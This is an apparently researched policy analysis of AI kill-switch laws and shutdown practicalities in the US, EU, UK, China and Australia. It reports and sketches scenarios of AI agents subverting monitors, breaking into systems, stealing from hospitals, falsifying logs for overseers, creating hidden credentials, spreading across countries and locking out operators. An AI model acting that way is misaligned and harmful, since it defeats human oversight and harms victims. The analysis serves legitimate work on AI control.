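The bill fits the incident OpenAI disclosed in October much better, because it lists subverting a monitor as an example of loss of control. If the two agents ran on a model that OpenAI sold, the secretary could have issued an order. The bill might therefore have covered the least damaging case but not the break-in that prompted its sponsors to act.

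### Fifteen days to report

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, the same time California allows for most incidents. A report on that schedule about the Hugging Face break-in could have arrived after OpenAI had stopped the last running version of its affected models.

Moran's separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has a shorter deadline. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. If both bills passed as written, a developer might have to report the same event to two departments on different schedules, and the department with the shutdown power could receive its report second.

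Homeland Security could act on a tip from a victim without waiting for the company's report, and the bill would let it subpoena documents and testimony. But officials would first have to suspect something, and under the bill a company would not have to report a near miss.

### Who gives the order, and how a company could challenge it

The Homeland Security secretary would decide, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The two officials consulted could not veto an order. But the secretary would have to consult them even in urgent cases, and the bill sets no time limit on their advice.

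The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown, and the bill's list of possible measures isn't exhaustive. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, warn operators and users where it can, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report.

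If the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while it waits. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the secretary has until noon the following Monday to reply, and the petition is treated as refused if no reply comes. A company that relied on this process could therefore be offline for a week without being told why its petition failed.

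The company also has 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review it, and need not petition the secretary first. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Federal courts can generally suspend an agency's decision while they review it, and the bill does not bar the judges from doing so. It is unclear whether judges would second-guess a security official within days.

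Only the company that received the order can use this route. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June directive against Anthropic, would need another legal basis to sue.

### Limits the bill leaves out

The bill requires the secretary to determine that an incident occurred, but it sets no standard of proof. A judge might well expect the secretary to show that an incident more likely than not occurred. That may be too strict, because even a small chance of a serious incident can justify a minor, reversible measure. Under that standard, a secretary who put the chance at 30% could not lawfully order even a five-minute pause. A more lenient standard might let the secretary shut down a major product on weak evidence. It would make more sense to require little proof for a brief pause and much more for a long shutdown.

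Orders under the Act would also have no end date, continuing until the secretary withdrew them or a court struck them down. Emergency grid orders and temporary restraining orders lapse after about two weeks unless someone renews them. The bill does not require the secretary to review an order, and it does not specify what a company must show before restarting its system. With an expiry date, the secretary would have to justify keeping the system off at a time when there should be better evidence than when the order was issued.

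The proportionality rule also has a gap, because it compares the measure only with the incident and not with the harm that a shutdown would do to people who depend on the system. The secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The bill does not repeat that requirement for orders, when it would matter most, although a careful secretary would consider the disruption anyway.

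### Fines

The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. In both cases the company must first receive notice and a chance to be heard.

The larger fine far exceeds the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the revenue test, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would make about $137 million a day, so a $20 million fine might cost it less than a full shutdown. The threat of a court order probably matters more to such a company. The attorney general could ask a federal judge to enforce the secretary's order, and a company that defied the judge would risk contempt.

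### Arguments for and against a mandatory off switch

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, argues in the press release from Lieu's office that no law currently guarantees that a developer can stop its own system. OpenAI's experience supports him, because the company needed ten days in July to find and stop every running version of the affected models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and thinks that developers who can stop their agents will release them faster and win more customers. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build good switches even without a law, though perhaps not to use them when the harm would fall on other people.

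The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Few people would tell a pollster they oppose an off switch, so the poll is weak evidence of support for this bill's details. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a Politico poll that suggests more clearly how worried the public is. Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in its development.

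The strongest reason to support the AI Kill Switch Act may be that the government stretched export law to take Fable 5 offline. The bill would put one official in charge, apply to American users too, and require a report to Congress. But it would exempt from public-records laws any nonpublic information that companies submit, and it wouldn't require the secretary to publish the reasons for an order, so the public might learn no more than it did in June.

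Opponents think a mandatory switch could itself be dangerous. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that it would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. Security researchers objected that other people might be able to use the government's access, and one of them soon found a flaw in the design.

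The comparison is only partly fair because, under Lieu's bill, the company would operate the switch. Officials would not get a button or access to the company's systems, and developers can already stop inference on their own servers. Still, a hacker who gained control of a switch that worked instantly everywhere could turn off a service that hospitals or banks relied on. Companies would need to protect the switch at least as well as they protect their model weights.

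In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Bambauer and Nguyen begin with a scenario they regard as science fiction, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control while planes are in the air and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A switch that needs those passwords would be useless, whatever the law required. This is a good reason to keep shutdown controls separate from the systems they stop, but not to do without them, especially since most incidents so far have been much less dramatic.

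### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower measure in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require advanced models sold in the United States to have an emergency shutdown mechanism but let the companies decide whether to use it, according to an Anadolu report summarised in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026). A company would then be judging its own product, although it would bear only part of the harm from acting too late.

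Kennedy's approach avoids the danger that a president might switch off a company for political reasons, which may be why he chose it. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, still blocked the bill on 16 September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can stop (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). The Senate has not voted on the bill itself.

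*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) also lists a Senate bill, S. 5417, which is probably Kennedy's, and a House bill by Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Both are among the proposals that would require companies to have a kill switch. Only some of these proposals would let officials order its use.

Other measures would act earlier than an emergency order. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give Washington the power to block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The power to block models might have suited the Fable 5 case better than Lieu's bill does. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders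 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Lieu is also drafting another bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections for people, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators said in mid-September that none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills was moving.

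### California's path

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and help create a kill switch. The order could direct state agencies to develop the idea, but a new power to shut down private companies' systems needs a law. On 18 November the state government published its recommendations, which include a power to shut down a system before a court reviews the decision, as well as the wider incident reporting and continuous outside oversight described earlier.

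Shutting a system down before a court reviews the order makes sense when agents can spread within hours. Lieu's bill also takes this approach, since a company must obey the order while it appeals. But the company has to start the appeal, and the bill gives the court no deadline. California's legislature could instead require the state to bring each shutdown to a judge within a day or two and to restart the system if the judge disagreed. Officials would then have more reason to be careful, because they would soon have to defend the order.

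Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill that results. California laws passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for them to take effect immediately. Federal legislation could override a state shutdown power before then.

The table includes the June 2026 directive for comparison.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
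|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident "has occurred" | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA's director | Petition to the secretary, which does not suspend the order; review in the D.C. Circuit | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company's own judgement | The developer | No government order to review | One senator blocked quick passage |
| California's recommendations | For the legislature to define | The state | A court, after the shutdown | Not enacted |
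| Export-control directive | A national security ground | Commerce Department | An ordinary lawsuit | Used in June, withdrawn after 18 days |

### Who decides, what goes off, and when

Klaassen and Frazier argue that the kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill names an official, so the first criticism applies less to it than to the proposals as a group. Kennedy's proposal would leave that decision to the developer, and California's would give it to the state. If several of these powers became law, a company might receive conflicting instructions in the same emergency.

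Lieu's bill does not make clear what would be shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that officials need to know where an incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. The bill offers a range of measures but no method for choosing among them, and it binds only the covered company, even if the agent is running on someone else's machines. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

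The most serious objection is about timing. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary could issue an order because an agent had concealed one minor action, but not because officials expected a model to attack a power grid the next day, unless the model had already done something on the list. The bill would rely on the secretary's judgment to prevent overreaction in the first case, and the secretary would need another law to act in the second.

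## What can other governments do, and who decides across borders?

American companies build most of the leading models, so another government that wants to stop one will usually need a foreign firm's help. The European Union can order a model off its market. China lists AI among its potential national emergencies. Britain and Australia would have to rely on general emergency laws, although people in both countries have proposed something more specific.

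### The European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission has had three enforcement powers since August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act makes developers keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also use this power to investigate a "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

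These requests are close to orders, because a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

The EU AI Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system includes taking it out of service or disabling its use, while withdrawal only stops further supply. A recall is therefore the nearest thing in EU law to an off switch, but it would apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep running the model elsewhere.

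An ordinary case would take weeks. It would take five, for example, if the Office gave a developer one week to send documents, spent two weeks testing the model and then allowed the minimum ten working days for a reply to the proposed measure. The Office must also consult a board of member states' representatives before testing, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

In an emergency the Commission could move much faster. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission can skip the ten-day hearing if the matter is too urgent, provided it hears the developer soon afterwards. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but doesn't expressly require one before a recall. The drafters probably didn't want the harsher measure to need less evidence, and a court might not accept that a recall needs no evaluation. If a court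 did accept this, the Commission could in principle request a recall within a day or two of learning about a danger.

The Office would first have to learn about the danger. Developers must report serious incidents, and an independent scientific panel can send the Office an alert. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so the Office has little power over a model that its developer never releases. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release.

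Under Article 79(5), national authorities can also order the withdrawal of an AI system that presents a risk if its operator fails to correct the problem in the time allowed, which can be up to 15 working days. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article on the website of the British industry group NEPIC, points to this power but says it is unclear how it would work for an AI hosted outside the EU that does harm inside it.

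### Existing powers in the United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's broadest emergency law, allows the government to make temporary regulations when an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. Threats to human welfare include disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, food or energy.

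The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can, presumably including closing a data centre. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Unlike the American AI Kill Switch Act, this law clearly covers harm that hasn't happened yet. But ministers must first conclude that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

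Export law is less useful. According to NEPIC, the Export Control Act 2002 doesn't mention AI but covers software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include AI. Like its American counterpart, the Act is mainly meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, so it would not directly stop a British company from using a British model in the UK.

### The British kill switch amendment

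The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now near the end of its passage through Parliament, would update Britain's cybersecurity rules and extend them to data centres. Part 4 would give the Secretary of State new powers to issue directions on national security grounds, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The Secretary of State might be able to use such a direction to restrict what a data centre does, but the Bill is meant to protect networks, not to stop AI models.

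In June Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding an explicit shutdown power. The text and its 11 sponsors, who came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and included one independent, appear in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). New Clause 12 would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

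- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of an important network;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the compromise was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause's phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" sets a standard of proof, and the AI Kill Switch Act has none. The clause also required that a break-in or breakdown had already happened, though the catastrophe itself did not need to have occurred.

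Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the government, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have restarted until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. These requirements go further than the American bill, which doesn't expressly require drills or set conditions for restarting.

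The clause gave companies less protection than TechRound suggested when it reported that operators would receive notice before a shutdown wherever possible and could challenge it in the High Court. The text required only written notice of "the action taken", as soon as reasonably practicable. Both the notice and the route to the High Court applied only when officials stepped in because an operator had broken, or seemed about to break, the rules on matters such as equipment and exercises. In those cases, the court could have cancelled or changed the requirements, or awarded compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

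The clause also applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It would not have covered a secret project with no users, even if its AI had escaped and attacked a power company. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, nonetheless told his followers on X that the clause would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

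MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after Washington's letter about Fable 5. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the record of the debate, including the full clause. The Bill went to the House of Lords without the amendment. Peers then called for a similar power, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

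In September the government rejected the idea. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office, which told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to deal with a model on American servers. But Sobel proposed something closer to being able to stop a model in a British data centre that is attacking British hospitals, and the argument is weak against that.

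Ministers also refused to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, but were exploring narrower action on national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

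The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). For now, British organisations that use AI agents must provide their own off switch. The National Cyber Security Centre advises them to make sure they can quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

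### China

In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Two months earlier, China's National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks as well as faulty software.

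TC260, a technical standards committee, provided more detail in its emergency guidelines for generative AI, published in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But they are guidance for companies rather than law, and they don't specify which official can stop a model.

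The Chinese government would use older powers for that. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services let regulators suspend a provider that refuses to correct violations, and have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the government can temporarily restrict communications across a whole region if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. These powers are broad and imprecise, and Chinese officials probably worry less than American ones about a company challenging them in court.

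According to Zhang and colleagues, China's weakness is preparation. Existing rules require security assessments before public release, but they mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems. The paper recommends requiring frontier developers to adopt safety policies that commit them in advance to particular tests, and to stronger protections once a model can do certain dangerous things. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is already similar. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release.

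The authors compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison is fair, and it means their proposals would do little once a model was out of control.

### Australia

Australia has a National AI Plan but no dedicated plan for an AI crisis. However, its critical infrastructure law lets the government direct owners of essential infrastructure to act when a serious incident affects it or is about to. If the owner of a computer system under attack is unwilling or unable to deal with the problem, the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene as a last resort, with agreement from senior ministers. The law covers some data centres but applies only to assets in Australia.

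In February 2026, months before the Medicare breach, an Australian security think tank published *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* in The Strategist. The article argued that the government's main crisis framework should treat AI incidents as a separate category. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon does none of these things, so officials could lose time deciding who was in charge. The article also recommended that the government agree beforehand on who could authorise each measure, rehearse those decisions, and build contacts with AI companies, data centre operators and the United States.

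The Medicare breach fit the existing definition of a cyber incident because an outsider had gained access to a government system. A new category in the framework would not have made OpenAI report sooner or got its email read faster. Contacts agreed in advance might have helped with both, since OpenAI would have known which official to call and that official would have known whom to question.

OpenAI's later answers to lawmakers and the correspondence that a minister published gave Australians a much clearer account of the failure, but neither gave them a way to stop an agent running on a server abroad.

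The table sets out what each government can do now and what people have proposed.

| Jurisdiction | Powers in force | Main limit | Proposals by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Demand information, test a model, and require its restriction, withdrawal or recall | Covers the EU market, and mostly released models | Powers already in force |
| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations and export controls | Nobody designed them for AI | The government's amendment on AI incidents; ministers oppose a kill switch |
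| China | Suspend services, block foreign ones and restrict networks | Cannot stop a model running abroad | Compulsory safety policies for frontier developers |
| Australia | Direct or take over the response to a serious infrastructure incident | Covers assets in Australia | An AI crisis plan |

### Built in one country, running in another

Suppose a Californian company runs an agent on rented servers in the Netherlands, and the agent breaks into hospital systems in Australia. The company can stop the agent within minutes if it knows about the break-in and agrees to intervene. Otherwise, the US, Dutch and Australian governments each have a reason to act.

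Australia has the strongest reason to stop the attack but the least power to do so. It can disconnect the hospitals or ask internet providers to block the traffic, but the agent can look for another way in. Dutch police and courts have authority over the servers and could disconnect or seize them, but they may not know about the attack at first. The AI Office can act against the company if the company sells the model in Europe. Because the company is in the United States, an American judge can order it to stop wherever its servers are, but somebody has to bring the case.

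Australia could also try to break into the Dutch servers and stop the agent. Governments disagree about when international law allows this, and the Dutch might reasonably object. When the US Justice Department took over the Coreflood network in 2011, it sent its stop command only to infected machines inside the United States.

Whether having several authorities helps or hinders stopping the agent depends on how far it has spread. While the company controls every copy, one willing government may be enough. If any of four governments could force a stop, and each had a 50% chance of doing so within a day, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%. Once the agent has copied itself to machines in four countries, all four governments must act. Even if each had a 90% chance of doing so within a day, the chance that all four did would be only 66%, and with ten countries it would be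 35%. These figures assume that each government decides independently. In practice a warning from one would prompt the others to act, so governments have good reason to arrange in advance how to send warnings.

No treaty settles what happens when governments disagree. The Netherlands might want to preserve the servers as evidence while Australia wants them shut down, or the United States might want a model to keep running because its armed forces use it. Each state decides for its own territory and companies, so a government can often shut down a model that people in other countries use, but it can rarely stop another government from shutting one down.

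### Who has to be told

Nobody in this example has a clear legal duty to tell Australia. If the incident meets the legal definitions, the company must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. Those bodies may share the information, but the rules don't guarantee that it will reach the victim's government. In the Medicare case, the Australian government found out because OpenAI eventually decided to tell it.

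The British Bill would help somewhat with incidents at British data centres. Business Quarter reports that operators would have to notify regulators of a significant incident within 24 hours, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They would then have to warn customers whom the incident had probably harmed. If the servers in the example were in London, this duty would cover the AI company, as the data centre's customer, but not the Australian hospitals. According to Telecompaper, the government also plans to limit international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia but not Brazil or India.

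Police have a faster channel under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires its member countries, including the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, to keep a contact point open day and night. These contact points mainly help with criminal investigations, for example by preserving data before someone deletes it. Australian police could use them to warn the Dutch, but the convention doesn't oblige the Dutch to switch anything off. China isn't a member.

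### When the home country switches a model off

Foreign users have little protection against a shutdown ordered by the developer's government. The June order against Anthropic cut off British customers without warning. According to NEPIC's article, Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, without compensating customers. The article also says that running a model in a British data centre would not help, because the company could still shut it down from abroad.

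Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, mentioned the Fable 5 order in the June debate as a reason to worry about Britain's wider dependence on American technology. She cited the competition regulator in saying that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80% of Britain's public cloud market.

The US government noticed such concerns. Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to a Reuters report of 22 July cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the next day. Even without the bill, it would have been hard to persuade people of Rubio's message, because the Commerce Department had withdrawn its order but kept the power to issue another.

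A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. It also advises Britain to run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", rather than try to build its own. Running a model locally protects the user only if the developer can't turn it off remotely, so this advice doesn't contradict NEPIC's warning about British data centres.

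If a local copy is protected from a political shutdown by Washington, the developer can't switch it off after discovering a dangerous fault either. Someone in Britain would need the power and the skill to stop it, so it is odd to seek local control of frontier AI while rejecting a domestic shutdown power. A guarantee of access between governments would run into the same problem, since it would need an exception for real emergencies, and the two governments would have to agree on what counted as one. Advance warning, the reasons for the shutdown and a few days' access to an older model would be easier to promise and would prevent much of the disruption.

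### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that governments should draft agreements before a crisis. It says crises seldom produce new kinds of governance but give governments the will to use existing plans, so whoever has a finished draft is likely to shape the outcome. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before countries were willing to sign.

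Such a draft would set the main obligations, wording and method of enforcement. Governments could then choose the parts that suited the crisis and rely on existing bodies to carry them out. They could also agree on "red lines" that, if crossed, would trigger a set procedure, such as sharing reports about AI-designed biological weapons. Governments could start writing more easily if they put off the hardest arguments, over enforcement and sovereignty.

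Those arguments would also matter most in the Australian hospitals example. A draft that leaves open whether the Dutch must act on an Australian request would save time on everything else, but governments would still have to settle that question during the emergency. Kigali is also an imperfect comparison, because it amended a successful treaty that was almost 30 years old, and nobody had to use the amendment overnight.

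A better example may be the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident that could send harmful radiation across their borders. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. They could start from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

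Chatham House also wants each country to prepare domestic crisis powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily limit a company's operations and contact their foreign counterparts. Courts would set boundaries, and strict transparency rules would discourage abuse. Automatic activation would save time, but it would make the powers depend heavily on the wording of the trigger, which neither the American nor the British drafters have got quite right.

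### Hotlines and shared notices

For the first hours of a crisis, Chatham House favours direct lines between decision-makers, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It considers large international meetings too slow for an emergency, though useful for agreeing on common terms in advance. It also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with the leading developers.

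In the hospital example, the warning might pass from the hospital to the Australian cyber agency, then to its Dutch counterpart, the data centre and finally the company. If each of these four steps took six hours, the agent would have a full day to act. If the Australian agency could call the company directly, the warning would take two steps and the agent would have 12 hours.

A hotline only works if the person who answers can act on the call. The official on duty may have no authority over a private company and may have to find a lawyer before acting, so each government would need to decide beforehand what that official can order or request. The government receiving the call also has to believe it. If a rival urgently demanded that it shut down its leading company's best model, it might suspect the rival of trying to slow its progress.

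A standard notice would help with this. It could include the model's name, if known, where it appeared to be running, technical traces that others could check against their own logs, and a contact to call back. When a model attacked Hugging Face in July, the company didn't know whose it was, but a notice from it with technical traces could have let every large developer search its own systems. Existing international bodies could also begin work without a new treaty. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could develop procedures for incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

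Allies will probably build such a system first because they already share intelligence. That is a sensible start, but an agent looking for somewhere to run will not restrict itself to allied countries. China has its own AI companies and data centres, and its government has been calling for emergency preparedness since at least 2025. Even rivals might agree to exchange notices limited to technical facts, since these would reveal few secrets.

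## Can a shutdown order be carried out?

An official with the legal authority to stop an AI system can rarely do it personally. Someone else runs the model, owns the chips or supplies the electricity, and may not know how customers are using what they provide. The order has to reach a party that is able and willing to act before the system does much more damage.

### Who controls what

Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort the possible measures by "intervention level", from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", a party with the technical ability to carry out the measure, which may not be the company that developed the technology. Most levels offer narrow and broad options. For example, a network provider can block one address or thousands,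 and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

In practice the levels look roughly like this:

| What someone can stop | Likely intervention owner | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One account's access to a model | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Little, if it is the right account |
| The harness, the software that lets a model use tools | The deployer or the harness's supplier | Other agents that use the same harness |
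| All inference on the developer's servers | The developer | Every product built on the model |
| Traffic to and from certain network addresses | Internet carriers or the data centre operator | Any other service that shares those addresses |
| Particular chips or servers | The cloud provider or data centre operator | Other work on the same machines |
| A whole data centre | The data centre operator | Every customer in the building |
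| The building's grid supply | The utility | Possibly nothing, if backup power takes over |

The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block the account with little effect on anyone else. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, taken by companies that have never dealt with one another.

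Someone also has to check that the measure worked. In July 2026, even OpenAI at first missed one running version of its own research models, and an outside official would have been less likely to spot it.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown systems are routine in heavy industry. At a refinery or chemical plant, these systems halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. But one company normally runs a refinery, and its engineers have worked out beforehand how to stop it safely. An AI agent may be using machines that belong to several companies, none of which has planned how to stop it.

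### The Brown University scenario, call by call

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six escalating steps, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid. Their scenario, outlined earlier, shows how each step might go. A medium-sized firm's agent, running in a shared data centre, has broken into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and is taking money from them disguised as consulting fees. Suppose some of the victims complain to an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and investigators trace the attack to the data centre.

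The official would probably start by calling the firm responsible for monitoring the agent. Its staff would find nothing wrong in their logs, because the agent has been supplying false ones. They would sincerely believe the agent was working properly, so the official would have to persuade them with evidence from the victims, who might be reluctant to share it.

If the firm believes the official, it can try the second step, which is to disconnect the agent and cancel its credentials. But the agent has created more credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list. The victims can help by cancelling any they find on their own systems. If there are 300 victims and 95% of them do this on the first day, the agent still has access to 15 organisations.

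The third call is to the developer, which can normally shut a model down but in this case has no control over the firm's copy. It can still explain how the model behaves and check whether other customers have the same problem, though it may want a lawyer to read the licence before it responds.

At the fourth step, the data centre operator can switch off the firm's machines and leave its other customers running. This is the most useful call in the scenario, but the operator has no evidence beyond a stranger's word that a paying customer's equipment is dangerous. It may refuse without a court order, or the official may be unable to reach anyone with the authority to decide.

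If the operator won't help, the official can turn to the internet carriers and exchanges that serve the building. There may be many, and missing one connection could leave the agent online. The legal powers to compel them are untested or poorly suited to the task. The sixth call is to the electric utility, which has no simple legal basis for cutting off a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing. Heatmap notes that the rules were also not written with a computing facility in mind that could affect people thousands of miles away.

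Colgan and colleagues found that officials can't lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies refuse to act, officials therefore have to go to court. How long a shutdown takes depends a good deal on the order in which officials make their calls. Suppose tracing the agent takes six hours, the firm takes 12, the developer takes two, the data centre operator takes eight to decide to refuse, and a court order takes 24. The table uses the same pace as before, one action every five seconds.

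| How the official proceeds | Hours until the machines go off | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Makes each call in turn, then goes to court | 52 | 37,440 |
| Makes every call, and goes to court, as soon as the trace is done | 30 | 21,600 |
| Does the same, but with papers already drafted and a judge on call, so the order takes 4 hours | 10 | 7,200 |
| Relies on a contract that lets the data centre suspend a customer at once, which takes 1 hour | 7 | 5,040 |

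The times are invented, but preparation would plausibly save more time than any new power to cut electricity. In the last row, tracing takes six of the seven hours. Colgan and colleagues list the difficulty of locating an agent as one of the weaknesses that could defeat a shutdown order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so more sites can run a model than could have trained it, and those sites can be smaller and less visible.

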